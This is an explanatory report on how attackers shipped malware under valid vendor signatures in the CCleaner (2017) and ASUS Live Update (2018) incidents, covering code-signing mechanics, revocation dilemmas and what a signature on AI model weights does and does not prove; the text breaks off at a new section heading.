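# Malicious Updates with Valid Vendor Signatures, and What They Mean for Signed Model Weights

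## What a code signature proves

Code signing attaches a digital signature to a program so that recipients can check where it came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. Vendors sign installers, drivers, firmware and updates, and operating systems check the signatures before installing or launching the software. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018) is a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with co-authors from the National Security Agency. According to the paper, a signature gives the recipient evidence that nobody modified the code and identifies "who was in control of the code at the time it was signed".

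When a program's code signature is valid, the program is usually the one the vendor meant to release. However, customers of Piriform (the maker of CCleaner) in 2017, ASUS in 2018, SolarWinds in 2020 and 3CX in 2023 received malware under the vendor's own valid signature, because attackers had broken into the systems that built or signed the vendor's software. Similarly, a recipient who confirms an AI developer's signature on a model's files can still doubt whether they are the files the developer tested. How far the signature resolves that doubt depends on what the verifying machine computes.

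### Digests, keys and certificates

Code signing starts with a digest, a short fixed-length value computed from a file, which changes if any byte of the file changes. The common algorithm SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so for practical purposes a signature on the digest is a signature on the file.

The vendor signs with a signing key, a secret value that only the vendor should hold. Anyone may have the matching public key. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* explains that the secret key generates a signature, the public key validates it, and nobody can reasonably calculate the secret key from the public one. Anyone who can use the signing key can therefore sign as the vendor. Microsoft's *Managing the Digital Signature or Code Signing Keys* warns publishers that any code signed with their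 keys appears to Windows to be theirs, even if a thief signed it and the code is a Trojan.

A public key does not identify its owner, so the recipient also needs a certificate, which is a statement by a certificate authority (CA) that the key belongs to a named organisation. The CA checks the organisation's identity and signs the certificate with its own key. Another CA may vouch for that CA, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the operating system already holds. Root keys generally do not sign programs directly. Cooper and colleagues explain that this lets the CA revoke one vendor's certificate if that vendor's key is stolen, and leave the root in place.

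Code-signing certificates expire, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut their longest permitted life from 39 months to 460 days, effective 1 March 2026. (The Forum is a voluntary body of certificate issuers and of companies, such as Microsoft, whose software relies on certificates.) Vendors often add a timestamp so that older programs can still be verified. A timestamp authority, an independent service with a synchronised clock, receives the signature, adds the time and signs the result. Verifiers can then accept a signature made while the certificate was in force, even years after it expired. Shorter certificates therefore limit how long a thief can keep making valid signatures with a stolen key, but they don't stop verifiers from accepting malware that was signed and timestamped before the certificate expired.

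A certificate authority (CA) can revoke a certificate, after which verifiers should no longer trust signatures made with it. The CA publishes a list of revoked certificates for verifiers to check. However, a verifier may go on accepting signatures timestamped before the key was compromised. This keeps honest old releases valid, but it makes the choice of revocation date very important. If the CA revokes from the day it heard of the problem, malware with an earlier timestamp keeps its valid signature. If the CA back-dates the revocation to before the malware was signed, every honest release signed since that date fails as well. Members of the CA/Browser Forum (2023) discussed this difficulty, and how a stolen key differs from a key that has merely signed suspect code. They noted that back-dating happened, though not very often, and that the governing internet standard does not allow it.

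### Signing and checking one small file

A file containing only the five letters "hello" has a SHA-256 digest of 64 hexadecimal digits, beginning 2cf24dba. If the h is capitalised, the digest begins 185f8db3.

To sign the file, the vendor's software combines the signing key with the digest. The arithmetic of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, is easy to follow if the numbers are tiny. Say the vendor's public key is the pair 51 and 3, and the signing key is 11. Use only the first two digits of the digest, 2c, which is 44 in ordinary decimal notation. The signer raises 44 to the power 11, divides by 51 and keeps the remainder:

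$$44^{11} \bmod 51 = 20$$

The signature is 20. Anyone with the public key can undo the operation:

$$20^{3} \bmod 51 = 8000 \bmod 51 = 44$$

A forger who knows only the public numbers, 51 and 3, has to find the private exponent, 11. Here that takes a minute, because 51 is 3 times 17 and anyone who knows those two factors can calculate the exponent. Real RSA signatures use a number hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor, and they cover the whole digest plus padding.

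The vendor ships the file together with the signature, the certificate and, usually, a timestamp. On arrival the recipient's machine does the following:

1. It computes the digest of the file it received. For "hello" the first two digits are 2c, or 44.
2. It takes the public key from the certificate and applies it to the signature, which yields the digest that the signer started from, again 44.
3. It compares the two. They match, so the bytes are the ones that the key signed. A copy with a capital H would have given 18, or 24 in decimal, and the check would have failed.
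4. It follows the certificate up to a root it already holds, and checks the dates, the timestamp and the list of revoked certificates.

Code signing works very well against an attacker who tampers with the file on a download server but doesn't have the vendor's key. The attacker can compute a new digest but can't produce the vendor's signature for it. If they sign with their own key, the certificate will either carry a different name or not be backed by a CA.

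However, none of the four steps checks what the file does. If the vendor's key had signed a file containing only the word "goodbye", the machine would have accepted it too.

### What Windows and macOS do with the result

According to Microsoft's documentation for driver developers, Authenticode, its signature format for Windows, identifies the publisher by linking the certificate to a trusted root and verifies that nobody has tampered with the software since the publisher signed it. Microsoft's *Digital Signatures* lists three conditions that Windows sets for drivers: the digests match, the publisher's certificate is in the machine's store of trusted publishers, and the CA's root certificate is in its store of trusted roots. The rules for ordinary applications are looser. Cooper and colleagues write that, depending on the configuration, an operating system may require a valid signature before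 installation or reserve some protected resources for signed programs. It may also leave the decision to the user or the administrator, since the company behind the operating system has not vetted the application.

Microsoft warned in the same introduction that Authenticode "cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run". Accountability was meant to provide the protection. To get a certificate, a publisher pledged not to distribute software that it knew, or should have known, contained viruses, and having its name on the file was supposed to deter it from breaking the pledge. That reasoning fits a publisher tempted to misbehave, but it is much weaker when an intruder controls the publisher's build machine, because the publisher doesn't know about the virus and the signature doesn't name the intruder.

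Authenticode also has a more technical gap. It protects a file's executable code but leaves some of the rest outside the signature, so that vendors can add further signatures and timestamps later. *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), the entry on signed malware in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, includes a group called MirrorFace that hid encrypted data alongside a signature that still appeared valid.

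On a Mac, the developer signs software with a Developer ID certificate, which Apple issues, and then someone submits it to Apple for notarization, an automated malware scan. Apple stresses in *App code signing process in macOS* that the two steps are independent and that different parties may carry them out. The scan usually takes less than an hour. If it finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket, which the developer can attach to the program. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that examines new software when the user first opens it, looks for the ticket on the program or online. Since macOS 10.15, Apple has required notarization for software built after 1 June 2019 and distributed under a Developer ID.

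Unlike Authenticode, notarization adds a check from outside the vendor, but a limited one. Apple states in *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* that notarization "is not App Review", and in *Protecting against malware in macOS* it describes the scan as a search for known malware. A new backdoor that resembles nothing Apple has on record can pass.

Notarization probably contributes more after the software is approved. Apple keeps a record of all the software notarized under each vendor's key, so a vendor whose key has leaked can look for releases it never made. Apple also applies new detection rules to software it has already notarized. To block a program, Apple can issue a revocation ticket, which refers to the digest of that one app, according to Apple's *Notarization*. This avoids the dilemma over dates, since the vendor's honest releases have different digests and keep working.

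### From review to verification

A program passes through many stages before a customer's machine checks its signature. A developer writes source code. Colleagues put it through review (the tests, audits and approval a program passes before release), and a repository stores the approved version. A build environment (the machines and software that turn source code into the program customers run) compiles it, along with libraries from elsewhere. Another step packages the result as an installer. The signing system signs the installer only after all these steps, and then a server publishes it and customers download it.

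SLSA, a set of industry guidelines on protecting this chain, lists what an adversary can do at each link. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the source code reflects what the producer intended and that nobody modified it after acceptance. Build integrity means that the package is built from that source by the producer's own recipe and that nobody alters it between stages. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, defines a build integrity threat as a way for an adversary to "introduce behavior to an artifact without changing its source code". These failures are harder to catch because reviewers could read every line of the source and find nothing wrong.

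The table follows a tampered program from each of these points to the customer.

| Where the change happens | Example | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Source, after review | An author wins approval for a harmless change, then swaps in another before the repository accepts it | Passes |
| Build | An intruder's tool alters the program during compilation and leaves the source alone | Passes |
| Between build and signing | Someone replaces the finished program in the queue for signing | Passes |
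| Signing | A thief signs a program of their own with the vendor's stolen key | Passes, until the CA revokes the certificate |
| Publication or download | Someone alters the signed program's code on a server | Fails |
| Publication, with an old release | A server offers an outdated signed version that has a known flaw | Passes, unless the updater also compares version numbers |

The upper rows pass because the signing system computes and signs the digest of whatever file it receives. If an intruder changed the file before signing, the digest matches the changed file, and the signature protects the malware against tampering just as it would have protected the genuine program.

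Some official descriptions have been imprecise about what a code signature proves. The white paper by Cooper and colleagues concludes that code signing gives assurance against tampering in the development, build, distribution and maintenance phases. Four months later, NIST published a bulletin by Cooper, Feldman and Witte summarising the paper, *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (2018), in which the same sentence names only distribution and maintenance. The bulletin doesn't explain the change, but the narrower version is correct, because a signature made after the build cannot reveal tampering that happened during it. Apple tells users that a verified signature proves that nobody has tampered with the software since the developer "built and signed it", but the signature cannot cover the interval between building and signing.

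### Three claims that a valid signature seems to make

When people call a release "properly signed" they tend to run together three claims:

- The file is unchanged since signing.
- The vendor's key signed it.
- It is what the vendor reviewed.

A verifier compares digests to test whether the file is unchanged. This is the strongest part of the scheme and has few weaknesses apart from oddities like the unsigned region in Authenticode files.

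The verifier also uses the public key and the certificate to check that the vendor's key signed the file. The result depends on how well the CA checked the vendor's identity, and it shows which key signed the file, not who used it. Vendors are often advised to keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and is built never to release the key. This makes theft much harder, but an intruder who can send files to the signing system can still get genuine signatures without ever holding the key. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat key theft and the signing of malicious code as separate threats, and trace the second to honest mistakes, poor governance, insiders, or a break-in to the development or signing systems.

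No step of verification tests whether the file is what the vendor reviewed. A good vendor takes care of this before signing. The white paper recommends that organisations vet code before signing it and consider requiring two people to approve each request, and in its firmware example the signing system checks the approvals before it produces a signature. A vendor that works this way has good grounds for confidence in its own signatures, but a customer cannot distinguish a signature that followed three weeks of testing from one that an intruder obtained overnight. Anyone who infers "reviewed" from "signed" therefore also assumes that the vendor's internal systems were sound when the file was signed. In addition, reviewers mostly read source code, while the signature covers the compiled program, and a customer who has only the compiled program and its signature cannot tell which source it came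 from.

MITRE considers malware with a valid signature hard to prevent because the technique abuses system features that are working as designed. Its entry lists the SolarWinds and 3CX attacks among dozens of other cases.

A valid signature on an AI model, as on other software, does not prove that the released files are the ones that were reviewed. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, and a developer saves many copies of them, called checkpoints, during training. Before release, a checkpoint must pass tests, audits and approval, which may include tests of whether the model will help a user do something dangerous. Weights have no source code that a colleague could read line by line, so reviewers learn about a checkpoint mainly by running it. The developer may then train it a little further, compress it or convert it to another file format before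 release. Any of these steps changes the bytes, and therefore the digest, whether or not it changes the model's behaviour in a way that matters. A signature on the released files will still verify, because the verifier compares those files with what the key signed, not with the checkpoint that the reviewers tested.

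## The CCleaner release of August 2017

On 15 August 2017 Piriform released version 5.33 of CCleaner, a Windows program that clears out unneeded files, with a valid signature and a hidden backdoor. By then the attackers had been inside Piriform's network for just over five months. They didn't have to forge a signature, because Piriform's own systems signed the altered program. Piriform claimed over 2 billion downloads of CCleaner, and users were downloading it about 5 million times a week.

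### From a developer's workstation to the build server

The antivirus company Avast, which bought Piriform during the intrusion, gives the fullest account of it. Avast has an interest in showing that the attackers got in before the purchase, but its dates are specific and come from log files and the malware itself.

According to Avast's *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation* (2018), someone used TeamViewer, a remote-control program, to log in to a Piriform developer's unattended workstation at 5 a.m. on 11 March 2017. The login worked at the first attempt, so the intruder must have already had the password. Avast speculated that the developer had used the same credentials for another service, which leaked them. The intruder twice failed to install malware because they lacked administrator rights, then succeeded by another method.

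At 4 a.m. the next day the attackers moved to another unattended computer and planted an early version of the second stage, which is further malware that attackers send only to infected machines they choose. On 14 March they infected the first workstation with the same program.

After some quiet weeks, which Avast thinks the attackers spent preparing their tools, they installed ShadowPad on four Piriform computers, including a build server, on 12 April. ShadowPad is a toolkit for controlling computers remotely, and this copy posed as a component of Microsoft's .NET software. Its compile date was 4 April, eight days before the installation, so Avast concluded that the attackers had customised it for Piriform. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) reports that ShadowPad's keylogger recorded what staff typed, including in Visual Studio,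 Microsoft's program for writing and compiling Windows software. The attackers used the passwords they collected to reach other machines on the network.

*Evidence Aurora Operation Still Active* (Rosenberg, 2017) noted that attackers had recently hidden ShadowPad in products of the software company NetSarang, and Kaspersky later linked it to the ASUS attack. Avast found copies from South Korea and Russia, and the oldest malicious file in the Russian case dated from 2014. Avast believes that the tool belongs to Axiom, a Chinese hacker group that it considers the likely culprit at Piriform, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Cisco's researchers confirmed that the CCleaner malware shared code with the tools of a group they call Group 72, but said this did not prove who was responsible.

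Avast completed its purchase of Piriform on 18 July 2017, while the intruders were still inside Piriform's network. Avast dates the first malicious build of CCleaner to 2 August, and the public release followed on 15 August. Avast initially thought the compromise might have begun around 3 July, the date of a certificate on the attackers' server, but according to the logs it began in March.

### How the altered program ran

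The CCleaner 5.33 installer contained 32-bit and 64-bit editions of the program, and the attackers altered only the 32-bit one. They also altered the 32-bit version of a related product, CCleaner Cloud.

When a compiler translates source code into a runnable Windows program, it usually inserts a short piece of start-up code that the developers didn't write. According to Piriform's *Security Notification for CCleaner v5.33.6162 and CCleaner Cloud v1.07.3191* (2017), the attackers hid their code in this start-up section. When a user opened CCleaner, the altered section unpacked a concealed program, started it in the background and then started CCleaner as usual, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

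Gorelik (2017), in *Morphisec Discovers CCleaner Backdoor Saving Millions of Avast Users*, thinks the attackers probably modified a file that Visual Studio supplies for this start-up code, which someone with access to the compiling machine could do. If he is right, Piriform's developers could have reviewed every line of CCleaner's own source code without finding the backdoor.

The concealed program first waited 601 seconds, probably to outlast automated analysis systems that run a suspicious file for a fixed period and record what it does. It then checked the clock and stopped if fewer than 600 seconds had passed. It also stopped if the user was not an administrator. In either case, CCleaner itself kept working.

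On the remaining machines, the malware collected each computer's name and lists of its installed software and running processes, and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. It could then download and run whatever the server sent back.

### The signature and the build path

Cisco Talos (2017), Cisco's threat research group, found that the malicious version of CCleaner had a valid signature, so checking the signature could not reveal the tampering. The signing certificate, which Symantec had issued to Piriform, was valid until October 2018. CrowdStrike's *Protecting the Software Supply Chain* (2017) independently recorded the same issuer and a valid signature on the installer and on two malicious 32-bit programs.

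Cisco Talos also found a second malicious sample with a valid signature, timestamped about 15 minutes after the first. The two programs CrowdStrike examined had compile times just over 12 minutes apart on 3 August. If these are the same two files, which seems likely, Piriform's systems compiled and signed two editions in quick succession, as they would for an ordinary release. Compile times alone are weak evidence, though. The installer for the same release had one from December 2015, and Avast's date for the first malicious build is a day earlier than CrowdStrike's, so there may have been an earlier build.

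The other clue was a build path, which shows where the machine that compiled the program stored a debugging file that Visual Studio creates by default. In the malicious CCleaner, it pointed to a release folder for version 5.33.

Cisco Talos inferred from the valid signature and the build path that an outside attacker had probably compromised part of Piriform's development or build environment and inserted the malware into the official build. The signature showed that the attacker could get a program signed with Piriform's key, and the path suggested that the program was built on Piriform's own system. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because someone with a stolen key could have altered a finished copy of CCleaner, leaving the path in place, and signed it again. Gorelik gives a simpler explanation, that the build machine signed the program automatically, in which case the attackers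 did not need to steal the key.

Cisco Talos could not exclude an insider. An employee with access to the development or build environment could have added the malicious code on purpose, and so could an outsider using an employee's account. The released file would have had the same signature and the same path in either case, so it could not show which had happened. Evidence from inside Piriform (the remote logins before dawn, the keylogger, and ShadowPad on a build server) made an outside attacker by far the better explanation.

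### One certificate for good and bad releases

*YARA rules for CCleaner 5.33* (2017), by the Belgian security firm NVISO, describes a search for the build path on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and scans them with many antivirus engines. The search found 235 files, most of them archives containing CCleaner. Twenty-three were programs, and most of these had no valid signature because other people had since cracked them or infected them with different malware. The signature check therefore still detected tampering that happened after Piriform signed CCleaner.

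Of the 23 programs, 22 were compromised. The exception was a clean copy of version 5.33 that Piriform had signed on 14 September, with a build number one higher than the malicious version's. NVISO couldn't explain it. Avast's *Clarifying what happened and outlining our next steps in protecting CCleaner customers* (2017) explains that it was the same program with the backdoor removed, which Avast sent to users as an automatic update where it could.

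Piriform used the same certificate for the malicious release, the clean rebuild and version 5.34, as the following table shows.

| Version | Date in 2017 | Backdoor | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.33, build 6162 | Released 15 August | Yes | Original |
| 5.34 | Released 12 September | No | Original |
| 5.33, build 6163 | Signed 14 September | No | Original |
| 5.35 | Released 20 September | No | New |

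A customer's machine would have accepted both build 6162 and build 6163, since both had valid Piriform signatures under the same certificate. To tell them apart, the customer needed information from another source, such as a warning from Avast or a list of bad digests.

The shared certificate also complicated revocation. Cisco Talos recommended revoking it, but a revocation date early enough to invalidate the malicious build would also have invalidated 5.34 and the clean rebuild, the versions Avast was asking people to install. Piriform first needed to release a version under a new certificate, which it did with 5.35. Cisco Talos warned that a new certificate would help only if the attackers no longer had access that would let them misuse it too. Avast moved Piriform's build environment onto its own infrastructure and eventually replaced all of Piriform's hardware.

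### How Morphisec and Talos found it

Morphisec's software, which stops suspicious behaviour in a computer's memory, blocked CCleaner installations at customers' sites on 20 and 21 August, less than a week after the release. The first was in Singapore. Nobody followed this up for three weeks. On 11 September some customers shared their logs with Morphisec, whose researchers investigated and reported the problem to Avast the next morning.

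Cisco Talos found the malware independently. On 13 September it was testing a new exploit detection product with customers when the product flagged the CCleaner installer. The researchers investigated even though the file had a valid signature and came from CCleaner's genuine download server. They say they notified Avast at once. Avast says it received the message on 14 September, when it was already working from Morphisec's report.

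Both discoveries came from watching what the program did on a running machine. When Cisco Talos published its findings on 18 September, only 1 of 64 antivirus engines on VirusTotal detected the malicious program. Cisco Talos observed that organisations rarely scrutinise files from well-known vendors as closely as files from sources they distrust. That probably helped the malware to last for four weeks.

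Avast and US law enforcement had the attackers' server shut down on 15 September. As a fallback, the malware calculated a set of domain names from the month and year, but the attackers had not registered them, and Cisco Talos did. Piriform announced the compromise on 18 September. It said it had waited because an earlier announcement would have hampered the police investigation.

### 2.27 million downloads and 40 targets

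According to Avast, 2.27 million customers downloaded the altered version. Not all of them ran the malware. NVISO pointed out that on 64-bit Windows the installer copied both the 32-bit and 64-bit editions to the disk, but the shortcuts opened the clean 64-bit one. The infected file could remain on such a machine without ever running.

Avast at first underestimated the damage. About 30% of CCleaner users also ran Avast's security software, and from their data the company concluded that the second stage had never activated, so it saw no need for customers to restore their machines to an earlier state. Cisco Talos then obtained files from the attackers' server, including a database covering four days in September. According to its analysis, over 700,000 machines had reported to the server in those four days, and at least 20 had received the second stage. The server also held a list of target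 companies, including Cisco, most of them in technology.

Avast later found that the attackers had copied an older database to a backup server. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) combines the two databases into a record that runs from 18 August and lacks only about 40 hours. It shows that 1,646,536 different PCs contacted the server and that 40 of them, belonging to technology and telecommunications companies, received the second stage. Those 40 were 0.0018% of the 2.27 million. The attackers seem to have used a mass-market program to get into a few corporate networks, and they revised their target list as they saw which companies had CCleaner installed.

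According to Cisco Talos, the files that the second stage placed on these machines had no valid signatures. The attackers no longer needed valid signatures, because the program they had already installed under Piriform's signature could run whatever they sent next.

Avast believes ShadowPad was to be the third stage, but it found no evidence that the attackers had installed it on any customer's computer. Cisco Talos was right, at least for the 40 machines, to urge affected users to restore from backups rather than just update. Updating CCleaner removed the backdoor but not anything else the attackers had installed. For the other 2.27 million users, the fuller record supports Avast's view that an update was enough, though the missing 40 hours leave some doubt.

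### The 2019 intrusion at Avast

Two years later, an intruder got into Avast's own network. According to Avast (2019), the company noticed suspicious behaviour on 23 September 2019. On 1 October, its staff went back to an alert about an attempt to copy data from the system that manages the company's user accounts, which they had dismissed as a false alarm. The intruder had used stolen credentials to connect through Avast's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach internal systems from outside. The credentials belonged to a user without domain administrator rights, which confer control over a company's Windows network, but the intruder had obtained those rights anyway.

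The intruder got in through a temporary VPN profile that Avast had left enabled by mistake and that didn't require a second login factor. Attempts to use it went back to 14 May. Avast then left the profile open on purpose so it could watch the intruder until it was ready to lock them out.

Avast suspected that the intruder was after CCleaner again. On 25 September it halted upcoming releases, checked earlier ones, and reported finding no malicious changes. Checking signatures alone would not have been enough, because the altered 2017 version also had a valid signature. On 15 October Avast sent users a clean, re-signed version as an automatic update, and it also revoked the previous certificate. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Avast security advisory* (2019) identifies the update as version 5.63 and places the revocation after it. In the forum thread *CCleaner v5.63 "Important Security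 Updates"* (2019), a CCleaner representative called the new certificate a precaution.

Avast sensibly made a replacement available before revoking the certificate. Revoking it first might have caused verifiers to reject the copies of CCleaner that customers already had, leaving them without a replacement. Checking past releases could not rule out that an intruder with domain administrator rights had obtained a signature on a malicious file and kept it for later. A suitably dated revocation would have made that file useless.

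In 2017 Piriform signed the clean rebuild with the old certificate two days after Morphisec's warning, and changed certificates only the following week. In 2019 Avast replaced the certificate even though it had found no bad releases. It also told investors in its *Business and Trading Update* (2020) that rebuilding the product environment after the attempted attack would affect product releases in the first half of 2020.

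## The ASUS Live Update attack of 2018

From June to November 2018, customers of ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, received malware from the company's update servers that carried a valid ASUS signature. The malware was an altered copy of ASUS Live Update, a tool that comes preinstalled on most ASUS computers and fetches new drivers, firmware and applications. Kaspersky, the Russian security company that discovered the attack in January 2019, named it Operation ShadowHammer.

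The ASUS attackers altered a program that ASUS had already compiled in March 2015, and got a new signature for it in 2018. They therefore needed a way to get files signed and a way to put them on the update servers, but not ASUS's source code or its build server. The CCleaner attackers, by contrast, probably inserted their backdoor while Piriform's own machine was compiling the program.

### Changing a finished program

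Kaspersky found the clean original of the 2015 program, so its researchers could see what the attackers had changed. A Windows program file contains code, which the processor runs, and resources, which are data bundled with the code. This file's resources included a second program, the updater itself.

In the earlier infected copies, the attackers replaced the program's main function with one that copied a hidden program from the file's resources into memory and started it. In later copies, they altered standard library code that runs when a program closes, making it jump to a short routine they had written into a stretch of unused zeros. This routine decrypted the hidden program and ran it. Kaspersky thinks they changed methods between the end of July and September 2018 to avoid detection. Marc-Etienne Léveillé, a researcher at the security company ESET, quoted by Tech Monitor, noticed that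 the CCleaner backdoor had also been in standard library code.

The attackers kept the file at its original size, so comparing file sizes alone would not have revealed the change. In one sample, they wrote their own 40,448-byte program over the beginning of the 1,662,464-byte updater in the file's resources and left the rest as it was. However, ASUS's original signature no longer matched the altered file, so the attackers had to get a new one.

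Kaspersky asked why the attackers chose such an old program but did not answer the question. The most plausible answer is that they could get files signed but couldn't build new ones. Vitaly Kamluk, who led the research, concluded the same. The old file was also convenient because the attackers had a tool that inserted a payload into it on demand. Kaspersky collected 230 different samples.

### Two certificates and no timestamps

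The attackers signed all the infected updaters that Kaspersky examined with two ASUS certificates. ASUS had used the same certificates to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files, including copies of its GPU Tweak and PC Link programs. They were therefore ASUS's working certificates, not ones that someone had tricked a certificate authority into issuing.

The signatures on the infected files had no timestamps. Kaspersky suggests that the attackers left them out to hide when they had worked, which would make other traces harder to find. But a signature without a timestamp normally stops verifying once the certificate expires. One of the two certificates expired on 1 August 2018, in the middle of the campaign, and the attackers switched to the other. They changed how they inserted the payload at about the same time, perhaps because they needed new signatures anyway.

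ASUS signed its genuine updaters with a different certificate, one with Extended Validation (EV). To get an EV certificate, a company has to pass stricter checks and keep the signing key in a hardware device. Kaspersky believes that the attackers simply had no access to ASUS's device. It inferred that they had most likely either copied the two ordinary certificates or abused a machine on ASUS's network that had them installed. (A certificate is public, so copying one helps a thief only if the signing key is stored with it.)

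If the attackers copied the keys, they could keep signing from anywhere until the certificates expired or the certificate authority revoked them, even after ASUS had removed the attackers from its network. If they signed on an ASUS machine, ASUS could stop them by cutting off their access. The attackers had both the expiring certificate and a newer one, which suggests lasting access rather than a single theft, but they could have taken both at once if they arrived after ASUS obtained the newer one. The missing timestamps would point to copied keys if ASUS's signing machines added timestamps automatically, but Kaspersky doesn't say whether they did. Kaspersky said it had no definitive answer about how the attackers signed the updates, and nobody has established this since.

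Because the infected ASUS files had no timestamps, ASUS should have avoided the dilemma over revocation dates that Piriform faced in 2017. A verifier cannot confirm that a signature without a timestamp predates the revocation, so it should reject the infected files whatever revocation date the certificate authority chose, and still accept genuine files with timestamps before that date. Kaspersky nevertheless thought that the 3,000 legitimate files made the certificates very hard to revoke. This would be right if many of those files also lacked timestamps. ASUS was also still using one of the certificates to sign new releases.

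### The archive that lacked the infected files

On 1 February 2019 ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of all its Live Updater tools from 2018 onwards. None of them contained the malware, and ASUS had signed them with different certificates. So the infected updaters had reached customers from ASUS's servers but were missing from its own archive of releases.

This is good evidence that the attackers worked outside the normal release process. The malicious CCleaner, by contrast, was an official release and would have been in Piriform's own records. It isn't proof, because an intruder who could reach the archive could also have deleted files from it, but it is consistent with the old program and the unusual certificates.

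ASUS could have caught the attack by regularly comparing the files on its update servers with its archive, which had no copies of the infected files. Customers couldn't make this comparison, but a public log of releases would have let them. A simpler defence would have been for Live Update to refuse any updater not signed with ASUS's EV certificate. The ordinary Windows check doesn't require a specific certificate, so it accepted the two that the attackers used.

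### Hundreds of targets and a much larger number of infections

Once it ran, the malware looked up the MAC address of each network adapter in the computer. A MAC address is an identifier that the manufacturer assigns to an adapter. The malware computed an MD5 digest of each address and compared it with a list inside the file. If it found a match, it downloaded a second stage from a server whose name imitated ASUS's. Otherwise it wrote a small settings file containing a date one week ahead, and did nothing more.

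The attackers stored digests of the MAC addresses instead of the addresses themselves, which hid the targets only from casual readers. The first half of a MAC address generally identifies the manufacturer, which leaves about 16.8 million possibilities for each manufacturer's code, and a computer can try them all quickly. Kaspersky recovered the addresses behind all of the digests it found, more than 600. They came from 14 lists of 8 to 307 entries.

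Some of these addresses belonged to more than one computer. For example, VMware's software, which simulates one computer inside another, gives the same address to a virtual adapter on every machine that runs a certain version. The attackers therefore paired that address with that of the target's physical Ethernet card, to avoid infecting other VMware users. They had evidently gathered detailed information about their targets beforehand. Kaspersky didn't know how they had collected the addresses or who the owners were.

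Many more people installed the infected updater. Kaspersky found it on the machines of over 57,000 of its users, and Symantec, another security company, found at least 13,000 infected computers among its customers. Estimates of the total are much rougher. In its first public notice, quoted by Tech Monitor, Kaspersky suggested that the attack was possibly affecting over a million users. CERT-EU's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), an advisory from the computer security team of the EU institutions, gives around 500,000. In its full report, Kaspersky said only that the exact total was unknown.

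The malware stayed idle on almost all of these machines, which helped it go undetected for months. Unlike the CCleaner malware, it contacted the attackers' server only from machines already on their list, so defenders had far less suspicious traffic to notice. The server went offline in November 2018, two months before the attack was discovered, and the researchers never obtained a copy of the second stage.

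### Discovery and the month after

In June 2018 a user posted a screenshot on Reddit of an "ASUS Critical Update" that had no name or version number. Other users uploaded a file they believed to be the suspicious update to VirusTotal, but according to Kaspersky it was not one of the infected updates and was probably ASUS's genuine updater. In September another user described a critical update with no name and a release date of March 2015. ASUS's American account suggested that he scan for viruses.

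Kaspersky found the first infected updater on 29 January 2019, using new technology in its products designed to detect attacks of this kind. Its staff met ASUS two days later and handed over a report. ASUS supplied its latest updater, which was clean. The two companies met again on 14 February and held a conference call on 20 February. On 8 March, Kaspersky sent ASUS the list of targeted addresses.

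Kaspersky gave differing accounts of ASUS's conduct. In March, Tech Monitor reported Kamluk's complaint that ASUS denied its server had been compromised and had been unresponsive since the meeting. In its full report in April, Kaspersky thanked ASUS for responding quickly just before the Lunar New Year holiday. The two companies were still in contact on 20 February and 8 March, but ASUS was slow to deal with the certificates. A month after the first warning, newly released ASUS software was still signed with one of the compromised certificates, and Kaspersky notified ASUS again. By late March ASUS had stopped using that certificate, according to Tech Monitor, but the certificate authority had revoked neither of the two.

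Revoking a signing certificate can disrupt legitimate software. In an advisory copied on TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, ASUS said it needed to revoke the signing certificate of several products and warned that legitimate programs, including GPU Tweak II, might not run normally until users installed newly signed versions. The advisory doesn't mention the 2018 attack and may be unrelated to it, although ASUS had signed copies of GPU Tweak with the compromised certificates.

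### What ASUS and the official records acknowledged

The attack became public on 25 March 2019, and ASUS responded the next day. ASUS (2019) confirmed "a sophisticated attack on our Live Update servers" and said the attack had put malicious code on a small number of devices. That is fair for the 600 or so targets, but one antivirus company alone had counted over 57,000 infections. ASUS released a fixed version, 3.6.8, and said it had added several verification mechanisms and stronger end-to-end encryption.

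ASUS's statement does not explain how the malware came to have the company's signature. Encryption can protect an update on its way to the customer, but this update was already malicious when it left ASUS's server. The new verification mechanisms may have been more useful, but ASUS didn't describe them. CRN's *Asus Response To 'ShadowHammer' Hack* pointed out that the company did not explain why the attack succeeded.

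More than six years later, the attack received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. ASUS itself submitted the entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59374* (2025), which was published on 17 December 2025 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The entry attributes the flaw to "unauthorized modifications introduced through a supply chain compromise", and again does not mention signatures. On the same day CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal agencies until 7 January 2026 to apply ASUS's instructions or stop using the product.

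The Hacker News (2025) traces CISA's entry to the 2018 campaign, not to a new attack. Malwarebytes' *CISA warns ASUS Live Update backdoor is still exploitable, seven years on* (2025) found no official explanation of the timing, but Malwarebytes suspects that the end of support for Live Update prompted it. Sources disagree on when support ended. ASUS's CVE entry gives October 2021, while The Hacker News gives 4 December 2025.

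The records also give different ranges of affected versions. ASUS lists those before 3.6.6, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database, whose data GCVE (2025) reproduces, lists those before 3.6.8. Neither range separates infected files from clean ones, because the genuine updaters that ASUS released in 2018 were clean and the infected files were altered copies of a program from 2015. Updating to a newer version is sensible for everyone, but a user who wants to know whether an old copy is infected needs to check its digest or certificate.

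### Signed games from three other vendors

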